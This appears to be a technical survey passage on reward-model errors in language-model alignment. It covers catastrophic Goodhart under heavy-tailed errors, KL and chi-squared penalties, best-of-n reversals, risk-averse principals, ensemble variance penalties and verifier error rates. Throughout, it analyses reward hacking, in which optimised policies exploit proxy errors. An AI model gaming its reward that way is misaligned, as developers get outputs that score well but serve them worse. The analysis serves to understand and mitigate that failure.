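*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the starting model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there are policies with an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model, and so an arbitrarily small KL penalty. Here a distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$, and light-tailed otherwise.

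To construct such a policy, take all outputs that score above a threshold $t$ and raise their total probability to $c/t$. They contribute at least $c$ to the mean score. For large $t$, the divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(S>t)} .$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. For example, suppose the probability of scoring above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. One output in a billion scores above 1,000, and these outputs average 1,500. Raising their probability to 1% adds 15 to the mean score, with a divergence of 0.15. Raising the probability of outputs above 100,000 to 0.01% also adds 15, with a divergence of 0.002. If the tail is exponential, $e^{-t}$, each of the same two changes adds about 10 to the mean, with a divergence of about 10.

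The policy leaves almost all of its outputs unchanged, so if the true rewards are light-tailed, their mean approaches its starting level as the divergence shrinks. The mean proxy reward can still be arbitrarily high. This part of the argument holds even if the errors depend on the true rewards. It applies to language models because the text so far and the next token fully determine the next state, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

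The outcome is much better with light-tailed errors. If the errors and true rewards are independent and both light-tailed, the mean true reward grows without limit as the penalty goes to zero, provided that the true rewards have no upper limit and the scores have a continuous distribution. Intuitively, this follows from the cancellation described earlier, because independent noise doesn't change how the optimiser weights different levels of true reward as long as the expected weights are finite.

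The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty the divergence would more likely grow than vanish, which might let true reward grow too. If the divergence is capped, they expect true reward to end up near its starting level, but they support this only with an informal model.

They do prove a similar split for an optimiser that picks at random among all outputs scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the mean true reward returns to its starting level if the errors are independent of the true rewards and have a sufficiently heavier tail. It grows without limit if the errors' tail falls faster than any exponential, meaning that the probability of an error above $t+1$ becomes negligible relative to the probability of one above $t$ as $t$ grows.

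### Errors that depend on the true reward

The favourable results depend heavily on the error being independent of the true reward. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues let the true reward be standard normal and add a normal error with variance 4 only when the true reward lies between −1 and 1. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, so it satisfies the noise condition of the 1970 theorem. Yet very high scores come almost entirely from outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1, so the true reward no longer grows without limit as optimisation strengthens. The footnote gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because within that range a higher true reward still makes an extreme score more likely.

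Raising the threshold can drive the mean true reward towards minus infinity, even when the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the true reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* by constructing errors with heavier tails at lower levels of the true reward. A developer who checked only the mean and variance of the error at each level would not detect this problem.

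A lighter tail is not always safer. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study a case in which bad outputs tend to have large errors that follow a power law. Selecting for high scores drives the true reward to its minimum, and does so faster when the power law's tail is lighter. But when the true rewards and errors are jointly normal, and the true rewards have the larger variance, the true reward keeps rising even if rewards and errors are correlated.

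### Measuring the tails of reward models

Heavy-tailed errors usually produce heavy-tailed scores, so Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores. They gave 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens to two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They then compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and estimated how fast the tails fell. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on the random sequences, which were ambiguous.

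Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored about 2 points above the average Llama text, but Llama was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.02 points, at a divergence of 13. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and could have missed higher scores. They think that if the errors are light-tailed, the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues saw most likely happened because errors depend on the true reward.

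Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To create heavier tails, they raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This preserves the order of the scores, so best-of-$n$ would choose the same outputs. Under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, however, the transformed proxy reward generally kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

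In another experiment, a policy was trained to search directly for token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model would overrate. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than that of a normal distribution, and a second reward model's score again rose and then fell. An optimiser can therefore produce a heavy tail that random samples from the starting model do not have.

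Both problems were milder with a Rényi penalty, which is more severe than KL on large increases in an output's probability. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends a related measure, the chi-squared divergence. Raising a tiny probability $p$ to $q$ adds about $q\log(q/p)$ to the KL divergence but about $q^2/p$ to the chi-squared divergence. In the power-law example, raising the probability of the one-in-a-billion outputs to 1% adds 0.15 to the KL divergence and 100,000 to the chi-squared divergence.

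They prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward that depends on the error only through the correlation $r$ between proxy and true reward under the starting policy. With all gains in standard deviations,

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

If the errors are uncorrelated with the true rewards, their variance determines $r$, so this guarantee ranks errors by variance, regardless of their tails. In a test on language models, using a penalty mattered far more than the choice of penalty. The median true reward was 16.9 with the best chi-squared penalty, 16.8 with the best KL penalty, 16.4 for the starting policy and 9.2 without any penalty.

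### A narrow error that becomes the worse one

Heavy tails can also reverse the ranking of two reward models under best-of-$n$. Suppose each candidate is equally likely to be correct, with a true reward of 1, or wrong, with a true reward of 0. One reward model has a normal error with standard deviation 1. The other is exact 99.8% of the time. In the other 0.2% of cases, its error is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the size of the error exceeds $x$ with probability $(10/x)^3$ for $x \ge 10$. Both errors have mean zero and are independent of the true reward.

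Rothschild and Stiglitz's order does not rank these errors. Below a target of 0, the average shortfall is 0.40 for the normal error and 0.015 for the other. Below a target of −10, it is practically zero for the normal error and 0.005 for the other. Variance favours the mostly exact model, by 0.6 to 1. Which model is actually better depends on $n$:

| Candidates $n$ | Chance of a correct winner, normal error | Chance of a correct winner, rare large errors |
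|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 99% |
| 100 | 94% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 54% |

With ten candidates, there is a 1% chance that any of them has a large positive error. With 10,000, about ten have one, and the candidate with the largest error usually gets the highest score, whether or not it is correct. For any given number of candidates $n$, everyone who prefers more to less agrees on which model is better.

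Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain the pattern in *Whether or Where?* using the curve of average true reward at each percentile of the score. The expected true reward under best-of-$n$ is a weighted average of this curve, with more weight on the top percentiles as $n$ grows. At $n=64$, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time. The expected true reward can fall as $n$ increases only if the curve turns down somewhere.

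When true rewards have an upper limit and errors are independent of them, the tail of the error distribution determines where the curve ends. With normal errors, the winner's true reward approaches the upper limit. With power-law errors, it returns to the average of a random draw. With Laplace errors of scale $c$, it levels off between the two, at the value that exponential weighting of exact scores would give with $b=c$. In the example with correct and wrong candidates, the winner would therefore be correct at most 73% of the time under Laplace errors with $c=1$. Strongly unimodal errors, which include the normal and the Laplace, never make the curve turn down.

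The reversal may occur only when the number of candidates, $n$, is too large to test. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues found clear declines for Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, which have heavy power-law tails. With 30 degrees of freedom, the results were still improving at 512, although in theory they must eventually decline too, so no finite test can rule out a decline at larger $n$.

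Evidence from real reward models is mixed. On public data with 32 responses per prompt, Gui and colleagues found few declines, all in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, none of four reward models showed a clear decline when they were given both the question and the answer. When one of them was given only the answers, the share of selected answers that were correct peaked at four answers per problem and was 6 percentage points lower at 256.

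### Optimisers that search over outcomes

All of these models draw candidates from a starting model or stay close to it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a more capable optimiser that understands its environment and can choose the policy whose outcomes have the highest expected proxy reward. They measure a proxy's quality by its mutual information with the true reward, which is the number of bits the proxy conveys about what the principal wants. They do not assume any distribution of errors.

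The principal's baseline $V_0$ is the best mean true reward available to a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the true reward. Marklund and colleagues assume that this baseline is reasonably good, and that perfectly optimising an unrelated reward would give much worse outcomes. An optimiser that does at least as well as a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, set no higher than the baseline, then needs a proxy with at least

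$$\frac{1}{p}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big)$$

bits of information. Here $\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ is a coin toss with probability $x$ of success, and $v$ is the mean true reward from optimising the best unrelated reward plus half its standard deviation. The number $p$ is the highest average probability with which a capable optimiser could bring about any particular outcome. If every specific outcome is usually out of reach, $p$ is small, and the proxy has to rank many alternatives correctly.

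With $V^\dagger=0.5$, $v=0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or only about 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement is prohibitively large, because describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes and a proxy might need to cover millions or billions of such outcomes. Their conclusion depends heavily on these estimates. The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one outcome's reward reveals nothing about another's. An extension allows groups of outcomes to share a reward, but still treats the groups as independent.

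Weaker optimisation changes the result. Marklund and colleagues add a KL penalty that keeps the optimiser close to the best uninformed policies. This is exponential weighting with $b=1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. They prove that for any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy with at most that much information lets the principal do better than $V_0$ at some value of $\lambda$. The proof requires that some of the uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. It shows only that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, so a developer with a particular proxy would still have to find out how strongly to optimise it.

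## Noise that differs between options, and when risk aversion matters

Risk aversion has so far played no part in ranking reward models for best-of-$n$. Each output had a fixed true reward, so scaled-up or more dispersed errors made the outcome worse for every principal with increasing utility. If one output is worth 5 and another 6, every such principal prefers the second, however much they dislike risk.

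With only two such outputs, any change in the noise is either good for all principals or bad for all of them. With three, principals can disagree about which of two noisy reward models is better, for example if one always leads to the middle output and the other leads to the best or the worst with equal probability. But they still agree that exact scores are best.

That agreement may not hold when an output's consequences are uncertain. A software patch can fix a bug or break something else, depending on untested inputs, and its score usually estimates only the average consequence. The score is then $S=\mu+\varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is the output's mean true reward, and the true reward is still random after the optimiser has chosen.

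### Gambles with the same score as their mean

In this example, the utility function is $u(x)=\min(x,0)$, which counts losses in full and ignores gains. One safe output is worth 0.1 for certain and has an exact score. Five other outputs are each worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of their scores is the correct mean, 0, plus independent normal noise with standard deviation $s$.

The optimiser picks the safe output only if all five errors are below 0.1. This has probability $\Phi(0.1/s)^5$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The safe output has utility 0, and a gamble has expected utility −0.5.

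| Noise $s$ | Chance of picking the safe output | Mean true reward | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.089 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.016 | −0.42 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | −0.48 |

Raising the noise from 0.05 to 1 lowers a risk-neutral principal's average reward by 0.085. The principal who counts only losses is worse off by 0.42, five times as much. In 85% of cases, the extra noise replaces a sure reward of 0.1 with a gamble. This change combines a loss of 0.1 with a mean-preserving spread of plus or minus 1, so everyone with increasing concave utility prefers the less noisy scores. Someone who needed a reward of at least 0.5 would prefer the noisier ones.

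A developer who compared average outcomes could easily miss this harm, because they would need about 600 chosen outputs at each noise level before the drop in the mean reached two standard errors. The share of outcomes that lose 1 rises from 5% to 48%, and detecting that rise by the same standard would take about seven outputs at each level.

Much of the harm comes from unequal noise. If the safe output's score also had noise with standard deviation 1, the optimiser would pick it 19% of the time, slightly more often than chance. When its score is exact, the optimiser picks it only 5% of the time, because at least one of the other five outputs' noisy scores nearly always has an error above 0.1.

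Noise can also help this principal. Suppose the optimiser chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 1.1 or −0.9 with equal probability, for a mean of 0.1. With exact scores, the optimiser always takes the gamble, and the principal's expected utility is −0.45. If the gamble's score has normal noise with standard deviation 1, the optimiser takes the gamble 54% of the time. The mean true reward falls from 0.1 to 0.054, but expected utility rises to −0.24. So adding noise does not hurt every concave principal, even when the original score is exact.

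Whether this noise helps a principal depends on how risk-averse they are. For the utility function $-e^{-ax}$, where a larger $a$ means more risk aversion, the noise helps if $a$ is above about 0.2 and hurts if $a$ is below that.

The noiseless score is exact only about the mean, and a risk-averse principal does not want to maximise the mean. If the scores gave each output's expected utility instead, no error could improve the choice for that principal, but principals with different utility functions would need different scores. A correcting optimiser that knew how the consequences were distributed would pick the safe output for this principal in both examples, whatever the scores were.

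### Choosing between unequally noisy scores

Even a risk-neutral principal should discount noisy scores. If true rewards are standard normal and errors are normal with standard deviation $s$, outputs with score $S$ have an average true reward of $S/(1+s^2)$, as in best-of-$n$, but now $s$ differs between outputs. An optimiser that takes scores at face value will pick an output with a score of 5 and $s=2$ over one with a score of 3 and $s=0.5$, even though the average true reward is only 1 for the first and 2.4 for the second.

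The score also leaves some uncertainty about the true reward, with variance $s^2/(1+s^2)$. For a principal with utility $-e^{-ax}$, the output is as good as a sure reward of

$$\frac{S-a s^2/2}{1+s^2}.$$

Every principal needs to divide by $1+s^2$ to correct for the optimizer's curse, but only risk-averse principals also need to subtract $as^2/2$. The two corrections can work in opposite directions, because dividing raises below-average scores. For example, a score of −3 with $s=2$ is worth −0.6 to a risk-neutral principal.

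The formula requires the distribution of true rewards, which a developer may not know. Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023) study how to choose when this distribution is unknown in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*. In their model, $n$ boxes contain nonnegative rewards drawn independently from the same distribution. The chooser sees an unbiased, normally distributed estimate of each reward, knows each estimate's standard deviation, and selects one box. The problem comes from online advertising, where the reward is the rate at which people click on an ad, and some estimates are based on much less data than others.

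The naive rule selects the box with the highest estimate, as a face-value optimiser would. It can do very badly if a few of the estimates are extremely noisy. Suppose that each of 1,000 boxes contains 1,000 with probability 0.1% and otherwise nothing, so the average box is worth 1. About 41 boxes have extremely noisy estimates, and the rest have exact ones. The best box with an exact estimate is worth over 600 on average. But the naive rule almost always selects a box with a noisy estimate, and by the paper's theorem its average reward is at most 4. In examples of this kind, the ratio of the best rule's reward to the naive rule's grows in proportion to the number of boxes.

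Mahdian, Mao and Wang (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations*, had found a similar failure with just two options and unbiased noise. They judged each rule by its average loss when the options' values are least favourable to it. By this measure, the naive rule's loss can be arbitrarily many times the lowest achievable loss.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that a linear rule, which subtracts $k$ times the standard deviation from each estimate before comparing them, does not guarantee any fixed fraction of the best rule's reward either, even if $k$ can depend on all the estimates and noise levels. The rule fails because the same $k$ has to suit very different boxes. The largest of 1,000 normal errors averages 3.2 standard deviations, so $k$ must be about 3.2 to stop 1,000 very noisy boxes from winning. But that also subtracts 3.2 points from a good box with a standard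 deviation of 1, which may be more than its whole advantage.

However, the proof uses a group of $n^{1/5626}$ mildly noisy boxes, and $n$ must be at least $2^{5626}$ for this group to contain two boxes. The theorem therefore does not show that such a penalty works badly in best-of-100.

Their rule picks a fraction between 0 and 1 at random, keeps that fraction of the boxes, choosing those with the lowest noise, and selects the box with the highest estimate among them. If a share $c$ of the boxes has sufficiently low noise, the rule obtains at least $c^2/20$ of what someone who could see every reward would obtain. If half the boxes qualify, this is 1/80, a weak guarantee, but one that does not shrink as $n$ grows. The rule depends only on the order of the noise levels, so a developer could use it without measuring them exactly.

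### Which outputs the errors affect

Errors can also differ between outputs in a fixed way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs and two proxies that each have a largest error of 0.9.

| Output | Probability under the starting model | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
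| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A greatly overrates the two rarest outputs, and proxy B greatly overrates the most common one. From these numbers one can calculate the mean true reward under best-of-$n$:

| Candidates $n$ | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
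| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With proxy A, moderate selection more than doubles the true reward, and the rare bad outputs dominate only when $n$ is large. With proxy B, any selection lowers the true reward. Wahi finds the same contrast for exponential weighting, where the true reward rises to 0.67 before falling with proxy A but declines from the start with proxy B.

The size of the errors does not predict this difference. Wahi also shows that when the policy moves away from the starting model, the average error changes by at most $M\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, where $M$ is the width of the range of errors. This bound is slightly lower for proxy B ($M = 0.95$) than for proxy A ($M = 1.00$), even though proxy B does worse.

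Rothschild and Stiglitz's order can't compare these errors directly because their averages differ under the starting model, at −0.01 for proxy A and 0.44 for proxy B. Subtracting 0.45 from all of proxy B's scores equalises the averages without changing any choice. Proxy A's errors have a lower variance than proxy B's (0.016 versus 0.21), but the order still does not rank them because proxy A has the larger extreme error.

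### Penalising disagreement between reward models

A principal who uses many outputs may not mind a gamble on each one. Suppose the principal's utility is $\min(x,0)$, where $x$ is the total from 10,000 independent gambles that each pay 1.1 or −0.9 with equal probability. The total averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100, so an overall loss is practically impossible. Errors in a reward model do not average out so easily, because a developer usually trains one reward model and uses it for everything. If that model is bad, the whole policy may be worse than the one the developer started with.

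Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, tried to reduce this risk by measuring how much scores vary across ten identically trained reward models, as they did for the Superman answer. On four sets of benchmark prompts, the variance of the ten scores for a single answer averaged more than 4. The difference in score between the preferred and the rejected answer also varied across models, so the models' scores did not differ merely by a constant.

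The ten models were not fully independent, because they shared everything except their output layers. The researchers trained one complete model, added nine more output layers, and then trained only the ten output layers, which contain 20,480 of the model's about 2 billion parameters. Ten models trained separately from the beginning would probably disagree more.

The method weights the KL penalty by the variance of the scores. If $\sigma^2(y)$ is the variance for output $y$, the policy maximises

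$$E_\pi\!\left[S(y)-b\,\sigma^2(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

The best policy is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{S(y)-b\,\sigma^2(y)-m}{b\,\sigma^2(y)}\right),$$

where the constant $m$ makes the probabilities sum to one. An output gains probability only if its score minus $b$ times its variance exceeds $m$. Even then, a high variance limits how much it gains.

Banerjee and Gopalan give a simpler formula, $\pi\propto\pi_0\,e^{S/(b\sigma^2)}$, and Banerjee and colleagues repeat it in their 2025 paper. The formula can't be right, because it depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. Suppose two equally likely outputs have the same score but variances of 1 and 4, and $b=1$. The simpler formula gives the more reliable output a probability of 68% if both scores are 1, 50% if both are 0, and 32% if both are −1. The correct probability is 74% in all three cases. The training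 procedure does not use this formula, so the mistake does not affect the experiments.

Both papers also prove that a variance-weighted policy is no more likely than an ordinary one to have a lower true reward than the starting policy. The theorem assumes independent normal errors with known variances and uses squared distance between policies instead of KL divergence. For three outputs with true rewards of −1, 0 and 1 and error variances of 9, 1 and 1, variance weighting lowers the risk from 26% to 20%. The proof omits the constraint that probabilities sum to one, but the result still holds under that constraint if the policy moves only a short way. In this model the risk depends only on the direction the policy moves, so a smaller budget would not reduce it. The theorem also doesn't limit the size of a loss.

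In the 2025 experiments, Banerjee and colleagues tested seven pairings of a language model with a source of scores, training 80 policies per method for each pairing. In all seven, the variance-weighted method lowered the risk of ending below the starting policy. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with scores from the ten reward models, the risk fell from 29% to 5%. In the other pairings, it fell by 5 to 29 percentage points. The two methods' mean true rewards did not differ significantly, but the results of ordinary training varied much more. If the results are roughly normal with equal means, those of ordinary training are a mean-preserving spread of those of the variance-weighted method, and every risk-averse principal should prefer the variance-weighted method.

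In six of the seven pairings, a language model gave each answer a range of plausible ratings. The score was a random draw from this range, and the researchers defined the true reward as its midpoint, so the errors averaged zero by construction.

The 2024 experiment, which trained 40 GPT-2 policies with each method, was less favourable. The starting policy had a mean true reward of 0.19. Ordinary training raised the mean to 0.34, with a variance of 0.06 across policies. Variance-weighted training raised it to only 0.22, with a variance of 0.012. If these results were roughly normal, about 27% of the ordinary policies and 39% of the variance-weighted ones would fall below the starting policy. A principal with utility $-e^{-ax}$ would then prefer ordinary training unless $a$ exceeded 5.

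A developer can also subtract a variance penalty from the score itself. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a distribution of possible rewards for each output and replace it with the single score

$$-b\log E\big[e^{-R/b}\big].$$

For a normal distribution, this equals the mean minus $\sigma^2/(2b)$. A principal with utility $-e^{-ax}$ and $a=1/b$ would be indifferent between receiving this amount for certain and receiving the uncertain reward. The penalty also cancels the equal bonus that exponential weighting gives to noisy scores, so even a risk-neutral principal may have a reason to use the penalty. As $b$ grows, the score approaches the average of the reward models' scores, and as $b$ shrinks, it approaches the lowest of them.

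The normal approximation can give a score that is far too low. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an output a score of 1 and the other two give it −1. At $b=0.2$, the exact formula gives −0.68, but the mean minus $\sigma^2/(2b)$ is −1.18, which is lower than any model's score. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also imprecise. Hahami and colleagues give a typical error of 71% for five models, and they stress that the penalty is useful only if the measured variance reflects how wrong the scores are likely to be.

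*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a different approach to risk by maximising the average score of the lowest-scoring fraction of a policy's responses, rather than of all its responses. This guards against responses with low proxy rewards, but it would not detect the gambles that yield +1 or −1, because their scores reflect only their mean.

### Errors that all the models share

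Ensembles are the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares such methods. Suppose the error of model $j$ on an output is $c+u_j$, where $c$ is the same for every model and the $u_j$ are independent. The variance across models then reflects only the $u_j$, and averaging more models removes only the $u_j$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, with unbiased proxies, the shortfall in true reward shrinks as one over the square root of the number of models. The shortfall does not disappear if the models share mistakes.

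A penalty on variance can then turn a correct choice into a wrong one. Suppose output X is worth 1, and ten reward models give it an average score of 1 with a variance of 1. Output Y is worth 0, but all ten models give it 0.8. X has the higher average score. If the developer subtracts half the variance from each average, X's score drops to 0.5 and the optimiser picks Y.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found shared errors of this kind in *Helping or Herding?*. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they built 25 reward models from five language models that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining. The 25 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but on two of the tasks, reward models built on different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best. Reward models built on the same language model tended to overrate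 the outputs that the others ranked first, so an ensemble built on a single language model, like the one in the GPT-2 experiments, misses much of the uncertainty.

Ensembles of five reward models worked better than single ones, especially when each member had a different base model. But some faults remained because all the members shared them. Summarisers still wrote summaries that were too short when trained for factual accuracy and too long when trained for quality, and assistants still overused formulaic answer formats.

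Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the reward models share. If an output's true quality rises by some amount and every model's error falls by the same amount, all the scores stay the same. They also compared ways of combining five reward models on 120 school mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers to each. The plain average picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and a rule that penalised disagreement did so for 10.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The test could detect only large differences, because the language model that wrote the answers was right 3% of the time.

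A developer needs outside evidence, such as known solutions, to find errors that reward models share. Scores from a stronger reward model are an imperfect substitute. Afrin and Shihab show that if a developer measures the other models' errors against these scores, the stronger model's mistakes look exactly like an error that all the others share.

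## Where the equal-mean assumption fails in real reward sources

Rothschild and Stiglitz's theorem concerns noise that averages zero at every level of the true reward. Normal errors and fair coin tosses meet this condition by construction, but the errors in the scores developers use usually do not. Those scores come from programmed checkers, unit tests, model judges and models trained on human choices.

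### Pass-or-fail checks

A pass-or-fail check that makes any mistakes cannot meet the equal-mean condition, which requires the average error to be zero for both correct and wrong answers. As before, the true reward $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the score $S$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A correct answer that fails has an error of −1, and no correct answer can have an error of +1 to offset it. The average error on correct answers is therefore $-FN$, where $FN$ is the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that fail. Similarly, the average error on wrong answers is $+FP$, where $FP$ is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that pass.

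The same argument applies at the ends of any bounded scale. If a judge rates answers from 0 to 100, any error in scoring an answer that deserves 100 must lower its score.

One formula combines the two averages. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, use it as the basic model for their survey of 58 studies of verifier errors:

$$E[S\mid R]=FP+(1-FP-FN)\,R .$$

The factor $J=1-FP-FN$ is the average score of correct answers minus the average score of wrong ones. If $FP$ is 10% and $FN$ is 30%, correct answers average 0.7 and wrong ones 0.1, so $J$ is 0.6. A perfect check has $J=1$. A check that passes correct and wrong answers equally often has $J=0$, and a negative $J$ means wrong answers pass more often. The first term, $FP$, adds the same amount to every answer's average score, so it does not affect comparisons between answers.

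Now suppose a share $p$ of the answers is correct. The check passes a share $p(1-FN)+(1-p)FP$ of all answers, which equals $p$ if $p\,FN=(1-p)\,FP$. The mistakes then balance, and the scores have exactly the same distribution as the true rewards. Here are three such checks when 30% of the answers are correct:

| Check | $FP$ | $FN$ | $J$ | Pass rate | Share of passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
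| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1 | 30% | 100% |
| Balanced mistakes | 15% | 35% | 0.5 | 30% | 65% |
| Coin that passes 30% of answers | 30% | 70% | 0 | 30% | 30% |

The distribution of a pass-or-fail score depends only on the pass rate, so Rothschild and Stiglitz's order ranks all three scores equally, even though one comes from a perfect checker and another from a coin flip. The errors in all three also average zero over the whole set of answers, so a developer who tested only the overall average would accept the coin flip.

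If false positives and false negatives do not balance, the means differ and mean-preserving spreads cannot rank the checks. First-order dominance does compare them, but misleadingly, because a check whose only mistakes are false positives produces scores that dominate the true rewards.

A developer cannot work out $J$ from the pass rate. A pass rate of 60% could come from a perfect check when 60% of the answers are correct, or from a check with no false negatives and a 50% false-positive rate when only 20% are correct. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show that developers cannot, in general, detect wrongly accepted answers from what they observe during training. Moya, Thornley and Lin obtain the missing information by auditing some answers for correctness.

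### Rescaling the verdicts

A developer who knows both error rates can correct the means by subtracting $FP$ from every score and dividing by $J$. A fail then scores $-FP/J$ and a pass scores $1+FN/J$, so the average is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. With $FP$ at 10% and $FN$ at 30%, a fail scores −0.17 and a pass scores 1.5.

After this repair, any two checks with positive $J$ have the same mean score on the same answers, so Rothschild and Stiglitz's order can compare them. One check is riskier than another if its value for a fail is at least as low and its value for a pass is at least as high. $FP/J$ is larger exactly when $(1-FN)/FP$ is smaller, which makes a pass weaker evidence that the answer is correct. $FN/J$ is larger exactly when $(1-FP)/FN$ is smaller, which makes a fail weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. The riskier check is therefore a garbling of the other,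 so this ranking coincides with Blackwell's and is the right one to use.

The two orders agree here because there are only two verdicts and two levels of true reward. With four possible scores, they can disagree, as in the earlier example of two reward models with the same score distribution.

Many pairs of checks remain unranked. A check with no false positives and 20% false negatives has the values 0 and 1.25, while one with 20% false positives and no false negatives has −0.25 and 1. Both have a $J$ of 0.8. Answers that pass the first check are always correct, so it is better for picking one good answer. Answers that fail the second are always wrong, so it is better for discarding bad answers without losing a good one.

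The repair assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. It also works poorly when $J$ is small, because it widens the gap between a pass and a fail to $1/J$. Gupta and Joshi note that a training correction based on both rates becomes noisy as $J$ shrinks.

### Scores learned from comparisons

Preference data do not determine a reward model's mean. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) prove in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can learn the differences between rewards under certain smoothness conditions. But the scale's zero point remains arbitrary and can differ between prompts, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

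A developer can make the average error on each prompt zero by adding a constant to that prompt's scores. The equal mean is then a convention and carries no information about the reward model. Choosing one constant per prompt also doesn't ensure that the errors average zero at every level of true reward. If three answers worth 0, 1 and 2 score 0, 3 and 3, the errors are 0, +2 and +1. Subtracting 1 from each score brings the average error to zero but leaves errors of −1, +1 and 0.

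The scale of the scores depends on how consistently the annotators choose. Suppose their labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with a true difference of $d$ between two answers, and a fraction $f$ of the labels then flip at random. The better answer wins with probability

$$q=f+\frac{1-2f}{1+e^{-d}},$$

and with unlimited data the reward model learns a difference of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$.

| True difference | Learned with 10% of labels flipped | Learned with 20% flipped |
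|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 |

For pairs with similar rewards, flips at rate $f$ multiply the reward difference by about $1-2f$. Raising the temperature, which divides the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, would have the same effect. Flips shrink large differences more, and no difference can exceed $\log\frac{1-f}{f}$, which is 2.20 for 10% flips and 1.39 for 20%.

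Flipping labels preserves the order of the answers if annotators compare all pairs equally often and fewer than half of the labels flip. The fitted scores then rank the answers by their share of wins, and flips turn a share $w$ into $f+(1-2f)w$, which keeps the same ranking. Best-of-$n$ would therefore choose the same outputs as before. For this reason, Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right. An optimiser with a KL penalty would move less, however, because shrinking all scores by a constant factor has the same effect as increasing the penalty by that factor.

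Rothschild and Stiglitz's order ranks noise from flipped labels backwards, because it rates the scores from noisier labels as less risky. For example, two answers that score 1.5 points above and below their average with clean labels score only 0.61 points above and below it when 20% of the labels are flipped.

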